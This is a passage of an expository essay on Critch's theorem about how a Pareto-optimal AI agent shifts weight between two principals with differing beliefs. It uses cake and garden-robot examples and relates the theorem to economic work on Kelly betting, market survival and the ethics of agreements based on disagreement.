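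### Two slips in the printed versions

The three papers use two definitions of Pareto optimality. In Critch's solo paper and the one by Desai and colleagues, a policy is Pareto optimal unless another policy is better for both principals. Critch and Russell use the stricter, more usual definition, which also rules out a policy if another is better for one principal and no worse for the other. All three papers allow a weight of zero, which is correct only under the looser definition.

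To see the difference, suppose Bob is certain that the cake will be green, while Alice is still 90 per cent sure that it will be red. Giving Bob the cake whatever its colour is worth 0 to Alice and 30 to Bob. The colour policy is worth 27 to Alice and also 30 to Bob, because he is certain he will get the cake. With all the weight on Bob, both policies maximise the weighted sum, but only the colour policy is Pareto optimal under the stricter definition. Requiring both weights to be positive makes the "if" direction true under that definition. This requirement doesn't exclude any Pareto optimal policy, because on a polygon every such policy maximises the sum for some pair of positive weights.

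The other slip is in the formal definition of the mixture problem, in both Critch's paper and the appendix to Critch and Russell. The definition multiplies the probability of each observation by the weight of the principal whose model is being used. But that weight already sets the odds of the coin toss, so once the coin has landed heads, the observation probabilities should be Alice's. With equal weights, the printed formula would give her a 45 per cent chance of red and a 5 per cent chance of green, which add up to 50 per cent instead of 100.

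Taken literally, the extra factor would also shift the weights when the evidence favours neither party. If Alice and Bob had identical beliefs and started with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, one observation would change the ratio of their weights from 9:1 to 81:1. The derivation in the body of Critch and Russell doesn't use the faulty line, and Desai and colleagues define the mixture without the extra factor, so the error doesn't affect the theorem.

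### The choice of starting weights

The theorem applies to any starting weights but does not specify which to choose. For the single cake with 90/10 beliefs, the choice is among five policies.

| Alice's starting weight | Red cake | Green cake | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | All to Bob | All to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| 0.05 to 0.18 | Split | All to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| 0.18 to 0.82 | All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 |
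| 0.82 to 0.95 | All to Alice | Split | 29 | 18 |
| Above 0.95 | All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 |

Starting weights of 0.9 and 0.1 leave Bob expecting 18 and Alice expecting 29. Whether Bob would agree to these weights depends on his fallback, which the formula does not include.

The economist John Nash's bargaining solution takes fallbacks into account by picking the point that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over them. The choice doesn't depend on the scale of either party's utility, since doubling Alice's figures doubles every product. If both fallbacks are zero, the solution is the colour policy, which is worth 27 to each party. If Alice's fallback is 23 and Bob's is still zero, the solution is the point where Alice expects 28 and Bob 22.5. The robot can reach that point by tossing a fair coin to choose between the colour policy and the policy worth 29 to Alice and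 18 to Bob.

Weights alone can't pick out this compromise. It lies halfway along an edge of the polygon, and the only starting weight for Alice that allows it is 9/11, the boundary between two rows of the table. At that weight, both rows' policies satisfy the formula, and so does every mixture of the two. Critch raises this difficulty and suggests altering the utility functions very slightly, so that the polygon's edges become curved and each pair of weights selects a single point.

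One commenter on *A fungibility theorem* goes further, arguing that an agent that carried out the bargain directly would not need weights. Under Nash's solution the weights depend on which options are available, so the parties must find their compromise before they can work out the weights. Another commenter replies that the theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist once the parties have agreed. Critch's proof requires no more than that for a single policy chosen once from a known set. But the parties are then really negotiating over their fallbacks, meaning what each would get without a deal, and Critch warns that this gives each side a reason to exaggerate its own. Under Nash's solution, if Alice has no alternative but persuades Bob that she has one worth 23, she raises her expected payoff from 27 to 28 and lowers his from 27 to 22.5.

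## In what sense do the parties bet against each other?

Critch interprets his theorem as a statement about betting. In one of his examples, Alice is 90 per cent sure that the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse will appear tomorrow, and Bob is 80 per cent sure that they won't. While they bargain over the agent's policy, Alice can ask for her goals to take priority if the Horsemen appear, and offer Bob priority if they don't. Both like this deal because each expects to get priority.

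Suppose Alice and Bob enter the bet with equal weights. Under the theorem, if the Horsemen appear, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 to 0.2, and Alice's weight rises to 0.82. If they stay away, the ratio is 0.1 to 0.8, and Bob's weight rises to 0.89. Based on their own beliefs, Alice and Bob each expect to hold about 75 per cent of the weight afterwards, on average. These expectations add up to about 150 per cent, which is possible only because they come from conflicting beliefs.

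Critch told Filan that the agent "settles a little bet" of this kind at every time step. Suppose a policy leaves out a bet that Alice and Bob both want, and that the agent could settle by acting differently after different observations. Adding the bet would raise the utility each of them expects, so the policy without it is not ex ante Pareto optimal.

Suppose the parties begin with a policy of always splitting the cake. Alice offers Bob her half if the cake is green in return for his half if it is red. She loses 20 if it is green and gains only 10 if it is red, because the second half of a cake is worth less to her than the first. But she is 90 per cent sure it is red, so her expected net gain is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. Bob's sums are the same with the colours reversed. The trade produces the colour policy, which raises the expected value for each of them from 20 to 27. They then have nothing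 left to swap, since trading back half of the red cake for half of the green one would make Alice lose an expected 9 and gain only 2.

### Disagreement, stake and consent

A bet needs a disagreement, something at stake, and the consent of both sides before anyone knows the result.

The parties must disagree about something that the agent will observe, and they must still disagree after one offers the other a bet. Normally, a stranger's eagerness to bet suggests that the stranger knows something. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, point out that in theory a rational bettor among rational opponents should stake nothing, because the market's odds carry at least as much information as the bettor's own opinion, but that people trade anyway. Critch avoids this problem by assuming common knowledge, though he says in a footnote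 that a "persistent disagreement" is enough if the machine has no way to mediate it.

Alice and Bob are betting the agent's later behaviour, not money. The loser gets less from the agent than they otherwise would. If the agent has nothing left to do, or if one action is best for both parties, a surprising observation still changes the weights but nobody wins anything. In the cake example, each party risks 20 to win 10, which is a good bet only for someone more than two-thirds sure of winning.

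A party consents to the policy as a whole, and may do so without thinking of it as a bet. Critch illustrated this to Filan with their own podcast. Suppose Critch assumes the recording service is careful with people's data, while Filan knows that it isn't. Critch agrees to take part and later finds that someone has violated his privacy. He describes this as two bets at once, since each of them had bet on liking the plan, and he lost his. The example doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because the theorem assumes that each party knows exactly what the other believes when agreeing to the policy. Critch doesn't know what Filan believes, and might have declined if he had.

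Some Pareto optimal policies contain no bet. If the robot gives Bob the cake whatever its colour, the weights may still change when the robot sees the cake, but they don't affect the outcome.

### Why weight is not money

Critch told Filan that a party that predicts badly keeps losing bets over how much control it will have. Thinking of weight as the casino chips in these bets helps show who gains and who loses, but the agent doesn't use weight the way a gambler uses chips.

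One difference between weight and betting chips is that getting cake doesn't use up weight. Suppose there are two cakes whose colours both parties regard as independent. Alice thinks each cake is 90% likely to be red, Bob thinks each is 10% likely to be red, and they start with equal weights. The first cake is red, so Alice's weight rises to 0.9 and she gets all of it. If the second cake is green, her weight falls back to one half because she predicted badly, and the robot splits that cake. Bob gets no extra share to make up for the first one. If Alice had bought the first cake with chips, she would have had fewer left to bid for the second.

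Abram Demski's LessWrong post *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!* (2021) suggests a better comparison, in which weights are like exchange rates or prices. If the current weights are 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob, the agent will take up to 9 units of utility from Bob to give Alice one more. Giving Alice the whole cake instead of half takes 20 units from Bob and gives her 10, or 2 for each unit she gains, so the agent does it. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the agent will take at most 1.5 units from Bob for each unit Alice gains, so it splits the cake.

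An exchange rate can also move without changing what anyone trades. Alice's payoff from a single cake is 0 if her current weight is below one third, 20 if it is between one third and two thirds, and 30 if it is above two thirds. Raising her weight from 0.50 to 0.66 doesn't change her share of this cake, but raising it further to 0.67 gives her the other half.

### Are the bets selfish or altruistic?

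These steps led Demski to doubt whether a self-interested party would bet its weight as the theorem prescribes. He had noticed that weights move just as money moves between people who bet by the *Kelly criterion*. This rule sets the fraction of their wealth to stake, given their beliefs and the odds, so that wealth grows as fast as possible over a long run of bets. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that if everyone follows it, at odds that balance the two sides of the market, each bet redistributes their wealth by Bayes' rule. For example, suppose Alice and Bob have $50 each, and Alice thinks a red cake is 90% likely while Bob thinks it is 10% likely. They will bet at even odds, and under the Kelly criterion each stakes $40. After a red cake Alice has $90 and Bob has $10, the same shares as their current weights. If each had staked half as much, they would have $70 and $30, which would not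 match their weights.

The Kelly criterion suits someone whose utility is logarithmic in wealth, meaning that each doubling of their money is worth the same to them. In an earlier post, *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*, Demski argued that the usual defences of the rule either assume such a utility or are weak. He gives the example of a traveller who needs $5 for the bus and has $2.50. A double-or-nothing bet on a fair coin is worth taking because it gives the traveller a 50% chance of getting home. Under the Kelly criterion, the traveller would stake nothing, because the bet has an expected profit of zero.

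A small change in a party's weight may not change any of the agent's decisions. Demski argued that a selfish party should therefore be indifferent to bets too small to affect a decision, and should seek out or avoid bets that could. Yet the weights follow Bayes' rule regardless of where these thresholds lie. He concluded that the parties are not betting for their own benefit. Their bets are altruistic, because they exchange weight in this way to keep the group's policy Pareto optimal.

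A commenter replied that ordinary self-interest explains the bets well enough, and asked what happens to the cake example if half a cake becomes more valuable. Before the robot looks, Alice and Bob both prefer the colour policy to splitting as long as half a cake is worth less than 27 to them. After the robot sees a red cake, Alice's weight is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.1, and it gives Alice everything under the same condition. So in this example the weights lead to a bet exactly when both parties would selfishly accept it. Changes in weight that don't change any action do no harm. On this view, the weight a loser keeps reflects how bad an outcome he was willing to risk in a case he thought unlikely.

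Demski agreed with the commenter and admitted that he had been confused. If a bet is a Pareto improvement, selfish parties will consent to it, or at least won't object.

Another comment under the post illustrates the selfish reading by supposing that every possible future really happens, and that each party's probabilities measure how much they care about each one. Alice then cares nine times as much about the red future as about the green one, and Bob the reverse. They trade influence in one future for influence in the other, as two people with different tastes might swap an apple for a pear.

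Demski may have conceded slightly too much, because the commenter's example uses equal starting weights. If Alice instead starts at 0.9, she expects 29 and Bob expects 18 under the theorem's rule, whereas with fixed weights she would expect 30 and he would expect nothing. A selfish Alice who already had a fixed weight of 0.9 would therefore refuse the bet. It looks attractive only when judged by the weighted sum of their expectations, which rises from 27 to 27.9 and is a fair reading of what Demski meant by the common good.

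But nobody owns a weight before the negotiation. Alice and Bob each have a fallback, and they choose between policies. If Bob will walk away from anything worth less than 18 to him, Alice cannot have the policy that gives her 30 and him nothing, so it is in her interest to accept one that gives her 29. The commenter's explanation therefore still accounts for why the parties agree to the policy. Demski's holds only as the narrower claim that we can't always explain a movement of weight by imagining that the parties wager weight they already hold. Someone asks in a comment whether the Kelly rule could follow directly from trades that benefit both sides, without going through Pareto optimality. Alice's position at 0.9 shows that it can't in general, at least if the trades start from fixed weights.

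### Paying to look at the cake

If the policy works by settling bets, the agent should be willing to give up some utility to find out who has won. This is a deduction from the theorem, not a published finding. For example, the cake might be in a closed box that the robot can open before deciding who gets what. Opening the box lowers Alice's and Bob's utilities by the same number of units, perhaps because the cake gets a little stale. Alice and Bob have 90/10 beliefs and equal starting weights.

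The colour policy is worth 7 more to each of them than an even split, so the robot should look at the cake whenever looking takes less than 7 from each of them. In any such case, splitting the cake unseen is not ex ante Pareto optimal.

This is odd, because neither party cares about the colour, and the colour tells the robot nothing about what its actions will do. Someone deciding alone has a reason to give something up for an observation only if it could change which choice is best for them. If Alice were the robot's only owner, she would take the cake whatever its colour, so she would give up nothing to see it first. Looking would also not be worthwhile if Alice and Bob agreed on how likely each colour was. If both were 90 per cent sure of red, the colour policy would give Alice 27 and Bob 3, and with equal weights the robot would do better to split the cake.

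The value of looking comes entirely from Alice and Bob's disagreement, and it grows with their confidence. If each is 70 per cent sure of their own colour, looking is worth 1 unit to each. At 80 per cent it is worth 4, and if both are completely certain it is worth 10. When both are certain, each believes they already know what is in the box, but would still give up almost 10 units to have the robot open it, because they expect the result to favour them.

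Looking is worth less when the starting weights are unequal. If Alice's starting weight is 0.9, looking raises the weighted sum only from 27 to 27.9, so the robot should look only if looking takes less than 0.9 from each party. Alice would rather the robot didn't look, since she expects 30 if the box stays closed.

The observation can be unrelated to the cake. Suppose Alice is 99 per cent sure that it rained last night in a distant town, and Bob is 99 per cent sure that it didn't. A bet on the rain would be worth 29.7 to each of them, compared with 27 for a bet on the colour. If either check would reduce each person's payoff by the same amount, and that amount is below 9.7, the robot should leave the box closed, look up the town's weather, and give the cake to Alice if it rained and to Bob if it didn't.

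## Was the result known in economics, and who wins in the long run?

Economists had solved a version of the problem by the 1960s, for people sharing something they can divide as finely as they like. Suppose the robot can cut a cake anywhere, and an extra crumb is worth less to Alice or Bob the more cake they already have. The value of the next crumb is their *marginal utility*. If their policy is ex ante Pareto optimal and both get some cake whatever its colour, then for each colour the product

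starting weight × probability × marginal utility

is the same for Alice as for Bob. If Alice's product were higher for a red cake, the robot could raise the weighted sum of their expected utilities by moving a crumb of red cake from Bob to her. But a Pareto optimal policy already maximises that sum.

In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, Blume and Easley (2008) derive this condition for any number of people and periods, with an extra factor for each person's patience. The probability in the condition is the one the person gave in advance to everything that has happened so far. Multiplying it by the person's starting weight therefore gives their current weight in Critch's theorem, before rescaling.

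With logarithmic utility, having twice as much cake halves the value of another crumb. The condition then makes each person's share of the cake equal to their current weight. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, and Alice gives red a 90 per cent chance while Bob gives it 10 per cent, Alice gets 90 per cent of a red cake and 10 per cent of a green one.

Other utility functions give different shares for the same weights. If doubling a person's cake cuts the value of another crumb to a quarter, odds of 9 to 1 in Alice's favour give her only three times as much cake as Bob, or 75 per cent of the total. The faster marginal utility falls, the less people are willing to bet.

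### Syndicates and markets

A syndicate is a group whose members decide together under uncertainty and share the payoff. In *The theory of syndicates*, Wilson (1968) asked when such a group behaves like one rational person, with a single set of beliefs and a single utility function.

Suppose Alice is 90 per cent sure that a cake will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. They have logarithmic utility and equal starting weights, and must choose between two bakers. One delivers 2 kg of cake if it is red and 1 kg if it is green. The other delivers 1.5 kg of either colour. Alice prefers the gamble and Bob prefers the sure amount. For a given colour, each gets a fixed fraction of the cake, so the fractions don't affect the comparison between bakers. The weighted sum therefore ranks the bakers in the same order as a single person with logarithmic utility who is 50 per cent sure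 of red. That person values the gamble at about 1.41 kg and takes the sure 1.5 kg. So a blended belief can pick the right baker, although the robot must still divide the cake according to its colour.

Wilson concluded that a group with different beliefs behaves like one person if and only if each member's payoff, in every state, is a linear function of the total. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983) corrected him in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*, showing that linear sharing is sufficient but that some groups behave like one person without it. Linear sharing is necessary if the group must behave like one person whatever its members believe.

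Markets can produce the same shifting shares without anyone designing a policy. Blume and Easley describe traders with logarithmic utility and equal patience who buy claims that pay one unit if an event happens next and nothing otherwise. The price of a claim is the average of the traders' probabilities for that event, weighted by their wealth.

With logarithmic utility, these traders bet as the Kelly criterion prescribes, so their shares of the wealth again match the current weights. The price of a claim is the average of their probabilities under those weights. If Alice and Bob from the run of four cakes start equally rich, a claim on red costs 0.60, halfway between her 70 per cent and his 50. After a red cake, a claim on the next cake being red costs about 0.617. The neighbour who began at even odds between their models would now give red the same probability.

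In this market, the starting weights come from what each trader initially owned. Consumption doesn't change the shares, because all traders consume the same fraction of their wealth.

### What Critch added

Critch and Russell cite none of this work. They looked at research on social choice, bargaining and planning with several objectives, and wrote that the multi-objective work did not deal with principals with different beliefs. Economists had studied parties with different beliefs, but for a narrower kind of decision. The traders in Blume and Easley's model care only about their own consumption, and their utility adds up over time. Everyone sees which state has occurred, and the traders' actions don't affect which state comes next.

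Critch's theorem needs none of these restrictions. Alice and Bob may both care about the same bed of beans. A robot that can water only one bed or the other can't shift a little water between them, so it can't equalise marginal utilities. The theorem compares whole actions instead. The principals may disagree about states that the robot never sees. The robot's actions can also affect what it observes.

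Like the economists' argument, the proof finds weights for which the policy maximises a sum, then splits that sum by history. The shifting weights were therefore not new in 2017. Critch's contribution was to show that they apply to policies in general.

### How fast the weight moves

Who ends up with the weight if the agent keeps running depends on what really happens, and the theorem assumes nothing about that. Suppose each cake independently has a 70 per cent chance of being red, so that Alice is right and Bob, who says 50 per cent, is wrong.

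In natural logarithms, each red cake adds 0.336 to Alice's log odds (a factor of 1.4) and each green one subtracts 0.511 (a factor of 0.6). Her average gain per cake is

0.7 × 0.336 − 0.3 × 0.511 = 0.082

Over 50 cakes, this adds up to about 4.11, which corresponds to odds of 61 to 1.

Those are the odds if exactly 35 of the 50 cakes are red. With 32 red cakes they are about 5 to 1, and with 38 about 780 to 1. The number of red cakes falls within that range about 72 per cent of the time. Bob has about an 8 per cent chance of being ahead after 50 cakes. Even a starting lead of 100 to 1 would typically last him only about 56 cakes. He agreed to the policy because he expected half the cakes to be red, which would have put the odds at 78 to 1 in his favour.

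The figure of 0.082 is the *relative entropy* of the truth with respect to Bob's beliefs, a measure of how badly he predicts. If the true chance of red is *p* and a principal says *q*, it is

*p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

It is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise. It is infinite for a principal who ruled out something that can happen, which fits the theorem's rule that such a principal's weight can drop to zero and stay there.

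When both principals are wrong, the one with the lower relative entropy gains on the other at a rate equal to the difference.

| True chance of red | Alice's relative entropy (says 70%) | Bob's relative entropy (says 50%) | Typical odds after 50 cakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.087 | 0 | 78 to 1 for Bob |
| 60% | 0.023 | 0.020 | 1.1 to 1 for Bob |
| 70% | 0 | 0.082 | 61 to 1 for Alice |
| 90% | 0.116 | 0.368 | About 290,000 to 1 for Alice |

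If the true chance is 90 per cent, Alice is wrong by 20 percentage points and still gains almost all the weight, because Bob is further off. If the true chance is 60 per cent, both are wrong by 10 points, but Bob wins in the long run because his relative entropy is slightly lower. He would need about 1,900 cakes to reach odds of 100 to 1.

According to Beker's lecture slides, *Asset Prices, Market Selection and Belief Heterogeneity*, Sandroni had already used entropy to determine who survives in a market where nobody predicts accurately. In Blume and Easley's logarithmic example, prices settle on the beliefs of the least wrong trader and stay wrong. Massari, in *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies*, points out that the market can thereby lose the accuracy of the traders' average belief. When the true chance is 60 per cent, the average of Alice's estimate of 70 per cent and Bob's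 of 50 per cent is exactly right, but the price moves from 0.60 to 0.50 as Bob gains wealth.

A tie doesn't lead to a steady compromise either. Suppose half the cakes are really red, Alice says 70 per cent and Bob says 30. They predict equally well, but each extra red cake multiplies Alice's odds by 7/3. After 100 cakes, a lead of ten for one colour is ordinary and gives odds of almost 4,800 to 1. In an endless run, each of them would hold nearly all the weight again and again. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that when traders tie in this way, their consumption can fluctuate wildly and prices need not settle.

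### Who keeps a share

A party whose weight falls does not necessarily lose its whole share of the cake, at least not immediately. Financial economists argued in the 1960s that accurate forecasters would grow rich at the expense of the others, but for decades nobody examined the claim formally. In *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, Sandroni (2000) notes Blume and Easley's earlier result that inaccurate traders can survive if everyone saves by the same rule and nobody maximises expected log returns. He lets traders choose how much to save and finds that, among equally patient traders, accurate forecasters prosper most and drive out the inaccurate ones.

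In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) extend this to any Pareto optimal allocation. They show that patience and beliefs alone determine who survives, meaning whose consumption does not shrink towards zero. Since the result doesn't depend on how people reached the allocation, it also covers an agent dividing goods under an agreed policy, if the rest of the model fits.

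The condition at the start of this section requires current weight times marginal utility to be the same for Alice and Bob. So as Alice's weight grows without limit relative to Bob's, his marginal utility must grow without limit relative to hers. Hers can't fall below a certain level, because she can never have more than one whole cake at a time. His must therefore rise without limit, which happens only as his slice shrinks to nothing.

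This requires that the total to be shared stays within fixed bounds and marginal utility grows without limit as someone's share approaches zero. Under these conditions, attitudes to risk don't affect who survives, but they affect how quickly the loser's share shrinks. At odds of 61 to 1 against him, Bob still gets 1.6 per cent of each cake if utility is logarithmic, and 11 per cent if marginal utility is inversely proportional to the square of the amount. In Critch's original example, Bob gets nothing once the odds against him pass 2 to 1.

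Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, explain why Bob would agree to such an outcome. He is certain that half the cakes in an endless run will be red, so he considers an endless run with 70 per cent red impossible. He is willing to give up everything he would get in such a run for more cake in the runs he thinks possible.

### Patience, missing bets and growth

A more patient person can outlast a better predictor. Blume and Easley combine patience and accuracy in a *survival index*, which is the logarithm of a person's discount factor minus their relative entropy. The discount factor is the value of a payoff one period later as a fraction of its value now. Anyone whose index is below the highest one sees their consumption fall toward zero.

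Suppose red has a 70 per cent chance, as Alice believes, but her discount factor is 0.90 and Bob's is 0.98. Her index is −0.105 and his is −0.102, so he ends up with all the cake despite predicting worse. The rule for current weights is the same as before, so Alice's typical odds after 50 cakes are still 61 to 1. But she cares much less than Bob about cake that arrives so late, and with logarithmic utility the robot gives Bob about 54 per cent of the next one. A principal can therefore hold almost all the weight and still get less than half the cake, because the weight multiplies a utility function that already discounts later cake.

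Accurate predictors can also lose when they have no way to bet against the others. Economists call such markets *incomplete*. In an example from Blume and Easley's survey, two traders put their savings into a single asset. One correctly expects their money to double each period, while the other expects it to triple. The optimist saves more. Ten periods after the two have equal wealth, the accurate trader holds less than 2 per cent of the total.

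Coury and Sciubba find that, whatever the traders' discount factors, a range of beliefs survives in incomplete markets, including some that never converge on the truth. These results don't contradict Critch's theorem, because an incomplete market is like a policy that isn't allowed to depend on the cake's colour, and such a policy may fail to be ex ante Pareto optimal. Some economists would restrict speculative bets anyway. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a welfare criterion for comparing such restrictions.

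If the cakes keep getting bigger, there is no limit to how much Alice can have, so her marginal utility can fall towards zero and Bob's need not become infinite. Who survives then depends partly on the shapes of their utility functions. If extra cake loses its value more slowly for Bob than for Alice, and the cakes grow fast enough, he can end up with almost all the cake even though she predicts better.

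Survival can also depend on whether people maximise expected utility. Condie, whose work Blume and Easley discuss, considers traders who hold a set of probabilities and judge each investment by the worst of them. If the economy's total output is certain, these traders can survive alongside accurate ones by refusing to bet. If output is uncertain, they vanish when the true probabilities are in their set, because they either give up the reward for bearing risk or take risks as if they held mistaken beliefs.

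### Principals who learn

So far, Bob has given red a 50 per cent chance however many red cakes appeared. He could instead start by treating every frequency of red from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, and learn from each cake. If 35 of the first 50 cakes are red, Alice's odds against this Bob are only about 6 to 1, instead of 61 to 1. They reach 61 to 1 only after about 5,000 cakes, if 3,500 of them are red.

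Learning slows Bob's decline but doesn't prevent it. His early uncertainty causes a loss that grows with the logarithm of the number of observations. Blume and Easley show that when Bayesian learners all consider the truth possible, only those with the fewest unknown quantities to estimate survive.

Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, find a similar effect among learners who aim for low *regret*, the shortfall from the best fixed strategy in hindsight. Even a learner whose regret grows only logarithmically can vanish when competing with a Bayesian who considers a finite list of models that includes the true one. But they find Bayesian learning highly fragile, because it requires more knowledge of the environment. With the cakes, for example, if the true chance of red is 60 per cent and Alice is certain that it is 70, the open-minded Bob typically leads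 by more than 4,000 to 1 after 500 cakes.

*Physical Extinction and Long-Run Pricing under Time-Varying Beliefs* (2026) describes an investor whose share of consumption falls to zero but whose beliefs still affect the prices of very long-dated bonds. Optimistic and pessimistic errors both reduce her consumption, but they can cancel out in the prices of those bonds.

Inaccurate beliefs can persist in other models that make different assumptions about how success spreads. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) uses *replicator dynamics*, in which types of trader become more common when they do better than average. Whether less rational types persist depends on how the types affect one another and on differences in the frictions they face. In *An Evolutionary Analysis of Narrative Selection* (2025), people who conform to others' beliefs coexist with overconfident and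 underconfident people. Blume and Easley complained in 2008 that economists often adopt replicator dynamics out of habit. Such models are weaker evidence about Critch's agent because its weights follow from Pareto optimality rather than from an assumed growth rule.

The survival theorems also take the sequence of events as given, but the garden robot's actions determine which predictions are tested. Alice's and Bob's models might differ only in what they predict will happen after the robot waters the tomatoes. If the robot always waters the beans instead, Alice's weight never rises, even if she is right.

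## Should an agreement that exists only because people disagree be honoured?

Alice and Bob both want the colour policy, but only because they expect different colours. If either of them persuaded the other before they signed, they would go back to splitting the cake. The theorem doesn't settle whether such an agreement should be honoured, and economists have argued about similar agreements for decades.

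### Could well-informed people still disagree?

Aumann's agreement theorem rests on the idea that people can learn from each other's opinions. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015) has an example that shows how much an opinion can reveal. Two people each draw a ball from an urn, look at it privately and put it back. Each must then judge whether the number of white balls drawn is even. Suppose one ball in ten is white. Someone who drew a white ball thinks the other person probably drew a black one, and so puts the chance of an even number at only 10 per cent. If both drew white, both give this answer. When they hear each other's answers, each can tell that the other drew white, and both become certain that the number is even.

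Filan suggested to Critch that, on this line of thinking, lasting disagreement between people who can talk is irrational. Critch doubts that people have a common prior or full common knowledge, and replied that on a scale where the theorem requires a 1, real people might reach 0.3. He added that when he talks for longer with someone who seems to disagree with him, they can always find some confusion or difference in what they know. That helps explain why disagreements last, but it also suggests that many bets between principals would rest partly on misunderstandings.

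Real disagreement seems to be common. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) cites the large volume of trade in financial markets as evidence of it, since related theorems imply that traders with a common prior would not bet against each other.

Alice and Bob may not want to settle their disagreement. If a phone call to the baker before they sign would tell them both the cake's colour, they would have nothing left to bet on, and with equal weights the robot would split the cake. Each expects 27 without the call and 20 with it, so both would rather sign first. Critch hopes that designers will build ways for the people who govern powerful AI systems to share what they know, but Alice and Bob would both refuse such help in learning the cake's colour.

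### Information for weight, and false reports

A party might, however, give up some starting weight in exchange for information that bears on what the agent should do, as Critch suggests. Suppose the garden robot can divide a bed in any proportion, and both principals have logarithmic utility, so that Alice's share of the bed equals her weight. Tomatoes give a full crop if planted at the right depth and a quarter of one if planted at the wrong depth. Alice thinks two depths are equally likely to be right, and Bob knows which one is.

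With a weight of one half and no information, Alice harvests either a half or an eighth of what the whole bed could grow. Under logarithmic utility, that gamble is worth the same to her as a guaranteed quarter. If Bob tells her the depth, she can get that quarter from only a quarter of the bed. She therefore gains from any deal that leaves her with a weight above 0.25, and Bob gains from any that leaves her below 0.5.

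The difficulty is that Alice has to compensate Bob for his information before she can tell whether it is any good. Critch tentatively suggests that each party state its beliefs as a function of the other's. A procedure would then look for a pair of beliefs that fits both statements. There may be several such pairs, and he leaves open how to choose between them.

A party can also lie about its beliefs. Alice gains by claiming to be only 50 per cent sure of red, and Bob has the same incentive to understate his confidence in green. If each can either report honestly or claim 50 per cent, their expected utilities, calculated from their real beliefs, are as follows, with Alice's first.

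| | Bob reports honestly | Bob claims 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Alice reports honestly | 27, 27 | 18, 29 |
| Alice claims 50 per cent | 29, 18 | 20, 20 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Alice and Bob each do better by lying, whatever the other does, but if both lie, the robot sees no disagreement and splits the cake. An agent that relies on what its principals report may therefore settle fewer bets than the theorem requires.

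### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Even when the parties report honestly, they may agree for reasons that contradict each other. Mongin called this *spurious unanimity* in a 1997 paper. In his main example, an international organisation offers to build a bridge from a poor country to its fast-growing neighbour. Some of the poor country's people want their old way of life to end, and they expect the bridge to bring in enough foreign goods and methods to end it. The rest love the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little more convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but the second group would oppose it if they believed the first group's forecast.

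Mongin argues that this agreement gives the organisation no reason to build the bridge. A bare preference is not a reason, so an outside observer has to look at why people hold it. Here their reasons conflict and the observer has no way to choose between them, so the agreement leaves open whether to build it.

The cake example fits the same pattern. Alice and Bob each expect 27 from the colour policy and 3 from its reverse, which gives Bob a red cake and Alice a green one. They agree only because they disagree about both the likely colour and who should get the cake. If Bob adopted Alice's belief, he would prefer the reverse. Mongin shows that if two people rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways and their probabilities differ at all, the standard axioms of rational choice guarantee infinitely many such cases.

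Gilboa and colleagues (2004) use a harsher example, in which two gentlemen agree to fight a duel although either could back down. Suppose that winning is worth 1 to each of them, backing down 0, and dying −5. Each will fight if he thinks his chance of winning is above five in six. Both may think so, but at least one must be wrong, because their real chances of winning add up to one. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that go to war because both are confident.

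None of this depends on anyone being foolish. Each duellist may reason perfectly well from his own prior.

### Is the cake bet anything more than a bet?

The duel is an easy case because somebody dies. To sort less obvious cases, Gilboa and colleagues begin with two trades with the same mathematics. In the first, two people each have an apple and a banana. One values an apple at two bananas, the other values a banana at two apples, and they swap. In the second, Ann and Bill have a dollar each. Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, Bill thinks there is a one-third chance, and each bets their dollar on the outcome they think more likely. Unlike a preference for apples, a belief about the price of oil can be mistaken, and Ann and Bill can't both be right.

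Their test requires everyone involved to prefer the change given their own beliefs. There must also be some belief that, if they all shared it, would make each of them prefer the change. Nobody needs to actually hold that belief.

This allows useful deals between people who disagree. Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million or lose the $1 million it costs to start. She gives it a 90 per cent chance of success but won't risk her own money. Barry gives it 30 per cent and puts up the $1 million in return for half the profit. He gains on average at any chance of success above one in six, and Agnes risks nothing, so many shared beliefs would support the deal.

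The cake bet fails because no single belief would make both Alice and Bob prefer the colour policy to half a cake. Alice prefers it only if she gives red a chance above two thirds, and Bob only if he gives red a chance below one third. Gilboa and colleagues prove that a pure bet always fails if the parties' initial holdings don't depend on the outcome and none of them likes risk for its own sake.

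The colour policy remains acceptable if it fails the test, but it no longer counts as an improvement on splitting, so splitting becomes acceptable too.

The result also depends on what the parties give up by not compromising. Suppose that cutting the cake spoils it, so that half is worth only 14. If both gave red a 50 per cent chance, each would expect 15 from the colour policy and would prefer it to splitting. The colour then decides who gets the whole cake, as a fair coin would, and the same policy passes.

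Two other tests are stricter about which beliefs count. Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, require everyone to prefer the change by each party's actual beliefs in turn. By Alice's beliefs the colour policy is worth only 3 to Bob, so it fails even when half a cake is worth 14. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, whose work Gilboa and colleagues discuss, ask which option gives the higher weighted total of utility under every belief that lies between those of the parties. With equal weights, the results are:

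| Test of the colour policy against splitting | Half a cake worth 20 | Half a cake worth 14 |
|---|---|---|
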